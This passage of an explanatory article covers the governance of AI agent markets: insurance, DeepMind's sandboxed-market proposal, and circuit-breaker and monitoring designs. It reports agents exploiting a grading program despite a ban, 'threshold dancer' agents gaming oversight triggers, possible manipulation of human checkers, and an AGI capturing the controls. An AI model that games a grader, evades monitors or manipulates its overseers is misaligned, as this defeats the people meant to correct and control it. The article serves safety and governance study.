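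Other companies sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian firm Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that cover losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched the same year, combines insurance for agents with a safety standard and audits. Such insurance could give firms a financial reason to run tests like the ones in the example.

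Insurers have little claims history to base prices on, and they worry about many customers claiming at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that the industry could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company whose agent gave wrong prices or diagnoses. He said it could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

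Agents that react to one another could produce such losses even when they run on different providers' models. An insurer can limit its exposure by capping its payout per event, but it must then define an event. If 300 manufacturers' agents respond to the same false report of a glove shortage, the insurer may treat all the resulting losses as one event under a single cap, while each manufacturer may argue that its own loss is a separate event.

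## Google DeepMind's proposal for sandboxed agent markets

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a market in which agents with different owners trade inside a sandbox, a controlled environment whose operator can identify, monitor, slow and stop them. If thousands of agents made the same mistake, the operator could stop them, whereas insurance could only spread the cost.

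Tomašev and colleagues are mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do any task people routinely do. They think it might emerge as a "patchwork" of narrower agents that buy one another's services, whereas most safety research assumes a single system that its developer can test before release. In their example, one agent finds a company's filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the calculations, and a fourth coordinates the work and writes a financial report. None of them could produce the report alone, so testing each one separately would not reveal what the group can do. A better coordinator could also suddenly make the group much more capable, even if the specialists stayed the same.

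Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, also expect that AGI may come from societies of agents. Nobody has shown that it will, but DeepMind's proposal doesn't depend on it, because the same controls would apply to ordinary agents that collude or spread an error.

The proposal has four layers of defence: the design of the market, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. Several layers protect better than one only if they fail for different reasons. For example, if the trading agents and the AI systems monitoring them ran on the same model, one trick might fool both.

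### The boundary

Agents in the sandbox would have no direct access to the web and would get outside data through approved gateways. A person would check their payments, messages and code before any of these affected the outside world. A completely sealed market would be safer, but firms couldn't use it to buy real goods.

The human check could easily become a bottleneck. Suppose the market handles 1,000 transactions a minute and 1% of them need a person's approval. If each approval takes five minutes, 50 people must be working at all times. Tomašev and colleagues accept that the volume of transactions may make such checks infeasible, and that a very capable system might manipulate the people doing the checks.

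The economic design comes from *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. They suggest giving agents their own currency, which owners could exchange for ordinary money only under supervision. A crash in the agents' economy would then spread more slowly to everyone else. They also suggest auctions for shared resources such as computing time, in which every user starts with the same amount of currency. This would stop wealthy users from simply outbidding the rest, though a more capable agent might still bid more cleverly.

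### Entry, deposits and reputation

To enter the market, an agent and any agents it created would each need a cryptographic identity tied to an owner whose legal identity the market has verified. Moltbook, by contrast, let anyone register an agent without a login. The agent would also need a certificate showing that it resists manipulation. Authorised overseers would need a reliable way to stop the agent and any work it had passed to other agents. Its registered role would limit what it could do, so a purchasing agent, for example, could not run code.

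*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes tying an agent's economic permissions to its test results, warns that low pass marks on entry tests undermine safety and high ones restrict trade. Full tests are also expensive, so the paper suggests quick screening, with a full audit only when needed.

Once inside the market, an agent would have to put down a deposit before taking on risky work. It would lose the deposit if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. A small charge per message could discourage agents from flooding the market. At one cent each, the ten messages needed for a normal purchase would cost ten cents, while an agent that sent 100,000 messages to probe a rival for weaknesses would pay $1,000.

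An agent would earn signed credentials for good conduct, which it could show to new trading partners. But Reid and colleagues report that language models give too much weight to praise when they summarise what agents say about one another. The researchers found no working reputation system that both corrects for this and prevents one owner from posing as many owners.

Penalties for misconduct also don't help when agents harm a market without misbehaving. In the simulated marketplaces of *Agent Bazaar* (2026), AI sellers undercut one another until they were selling below cost. The low prices helped buyers, but sellers can't stay in business that way. The researchers then trained agents based on how the whole market fared, but an operator could do this only with agents whose models it was allowed to change.

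### Monitoring the whole population

The operator would record which agents deal with which, and look for groups that are becoming unusually powerful. Warning signs include a sudden jump in the problems a group can solve, especially if its agents are also accumulating computing power. The monitoring software would have to keep track of agents even when they copy themselves, disappear or act through others.

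People can't review all the activity in a large agent market, so *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes three tiers of oversight. AI overseers enforce simple rules and flag anything unusual, a second automated system can freeze an account or transaction while it collects evidence, and human experts decide the hardest cases.

An experiment at DeepMind suggests that operators might have little time to stop misbehaviour from spreading between agents. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports that the company gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on. One agent found a way to exploit the program that graded the answers, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. About 14% of the agents cheated, although their instructions forbade it, and around a quarter reported the cheating. An operator could therefore use agents' reports as another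 source of warnings. But these agents all belonged to DeepMind, and an agent working for a competitor might have a reason to file false reports.

### How the circuit breaker would work

Tomašev and colleagues suggest signals that could trigger the circuit breaker, including a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking over a resource, and agents creating new tools unusually fast. The first responses would be local, such as higher fees or limits on how often the busiest agents can act. The last response would be to pause all non-essential activity throughout the market.

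They give no numbers. Suppose that a market for factory supplies has 2,000 purchasing agents and uses these invented thresholds:

| Signal | Normal level | Higher fees | Rate limits | General pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions per minute | 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Largest share of truck space booked by one group | 10% | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| New tools that agents offer one another, per hour | 5 | 20 | 50 | 100 |

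On Monday a storm closes a port. Within a minute, 1,200 purchasing agents each make ten transactions to cancel and rebook deliveries. Usual traffic brings the total to 13,000, so the market pauses. Staff take 40 minutes to establish that the agents are doing what their owners want, and the false alarm holds up the rebookings and about 40,000 ordinary transactions. A hospital's order gets through only if the operator had classed it as essential.

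On Tuesday the breaker fails to trip during a real cascade. A popular product-data service mistakenly lists a carton of 50 pairs of gloves as one pair. Over eight hours, each of the 150 purchasing agents that rely on the service orders 2,000 cartons when it needs only 2,000 pairs. The orders add less than one transaction a minute and go to a dozen suppliers, so no group books much of the truck space, and nobody has created a new tool. The suppliers' agents order replacement stock, the factories' agents buy more rubber, and the buyers are left with 14.7 million surplus pairs.

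Lower thresholds would have caused more false alarms on Monday without catching Tuesday's error. The operator needed a different signal, such as the size of each order compared with what that buyer normally purchases. The existing signals are better suited to detecting sudden reactions. Wang and Saxena recall that in April 2013 a false tweet from a hijacked news account wiped out $136 billion in minutes because automated systems traded on it before anyone checked it. A similar burst of trading between agents would probably trip the breaker.

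After a halt, the market would return to full operation once the operator had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. The proposal sets no time limit for this and does not specify who would make the final decision. Members would therefore know less than stock traders do about when trading will resume. An operator could reduce the uncertainty by promising a first decision within 30 minutes and then restarting with temporary rate limits. If staff still didn't know the cause after 30 minutes, they would have to choose between a costly delay and a risky restart.

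### Thresholds that agents cannot game

In *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) tested how strict a circuit breaker should be. They simulated a small market in which every transaction received an estimated probability of being harmful. The breaker temporarily froze an agent when the average probability for its recent transactions crossed a threshold.

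| Threshold for freezing an agent | Average probability of harm | Total benefit to the agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.335 | 38 |
| 0.35 | 0.300 | 109 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 144 |
| 0.65 or 0.80 | 0.327 | 147 |

The strictest setting was the worst on both measures, probably because it froze useful agents too. Aiersilan and Savitt prefer 0.35, which gave the least harm. But raising the threshold from 0.35 to 0.65 increased the benefit by 35% and the harm by only 9%, so an operator who cared more about trade could reasonably choose 0.65.

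In another scenario, three of the eight agents were "threshold dancers", which behaved just well enough to avoid being frozen. The agents' total benefit rose to 355, but the average probability of harm was 0.353 and every run failed the researchers' success criteria. Most of the agents in these experiments followed fixed scripts, so the results show that agents can game a threshold, but not how well a real agent would do it.

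Tomašev and colleagues expect capable agents to do the same, for example by spreading out a burst of transactions. Like Reid and colleagues, they want the operator to keep the triggers secret, and they also want it to keep changing the measures it monitors. Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI: A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety*, instead propose making the rules and sanctions public, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did in their collusion experiment. An operator could combine the two approaches by publishing the rules and penalties while hiding exactly how it detects violations.

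Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to notice. If the market slowed one supplier's agents just before a large auction, the supplier could not tell whether its agents had really crossed a threshold. An outside auditor with access to the settings could check, if the operator did not choose or pay the auditor.

### Who would run the market?

The proposal calls for several independent oversight bodies but doesn't name an operator. Google has the technical skill, but it sells AI models and would be overseeing its competitors' agents. A body owned by its members would be more neutral, though the stock exchanges' long dispute over paying for their audit trail suggests it could be slow and prone to disputes. A government agency could compel firms to take part, but only within its own country.

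Whoever ran the central systems would have a great deal of power. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful company, or even a patchwork AGI, might capture these systems and disable the controls or use them as weapons. They see a basic conflict between a decentralised market and central enforcement, and leave resolving it to future work.

Outside regulation is meant to keep the market and its members accountable through safety standards, international coordination and limits on how much computing power one group may accumulate. If the market required insurance, insurers could keep out an agent with weak controls by refusing to cover it. Courts might also treat a coordinated group of agents as a single legal entity, like a company. An injured person would then not have to identify the agent at fault, but the group would have no assets of its own unless its owners had put down deposits.

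Reid and colleagues found that no one has the authority to run such controls across several platforms. No standards body has brought the operators together, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted everyone's agents and caused losses. Members of a single market could agree not to sue over a pause made in good faith, but that agreement would not bind outsiders, such as a hospital whose delivery was delayed by the pause.

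### Why firms would join, and who would stay outside

Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careful firms could lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that certified agents will be able to charge more. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), another design for an agent economy, considers the problem unsolved and warns that certification could penalise the firms that comply.

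Joining might still be worthwhile for the glove buyer. If membership adds 2% to a $4,000 order, it costs $80. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the agent will order $200,000 of gloves by mistake and the market would catch it, membership saves the buyer about $196 on average, before the fee. But in a cascade, other firms bear much of the loss, so a buyer that ignores their losses will pay less for protection than it is worth to everyone.

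*Virtual Agent Economies* describes the boundary around agent markets as a collective problem, since no single firm can separate agents from the rest of the economy. The paper raises the possibility of making it illegal to deal with unregistered agents. This would give firms a strong reason to register their agents, but it could also exclude small businesses and hobbyists who can't afford certification. Suppliers would also have to recognise agents pretending to be human customers.

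A firm could keep one agent in the market and run another outside it unless this were banned. The market's operator could pause the first but might not know that the second existed. Reid and colleagues point out that monitoring depends on a platform that sits between the agents, and no such platform exists on the open internet. Methods for combining partial information from volunteers are at an early stage.

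The DeepMind researchers agree that much of their design is unbuilt. They describe many of the measures as open research problems and want to begin with narrow, controllable markets. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests supervised pilots, such as managing a university campus's electricity, running a city's autonomous delivery vehicles or allocating water in a farming district. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues wrote that nobody had used the paper's ideas for decentralised governance at scale. The tests published this year have been simulations or experiments inside one company.

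The campus would probably be the easiest place to start, but a university could switch off all its own agents without a special market. The farming district would be a better test, because the farmers compete for the same water and any of them could leave the market and keep pumping.
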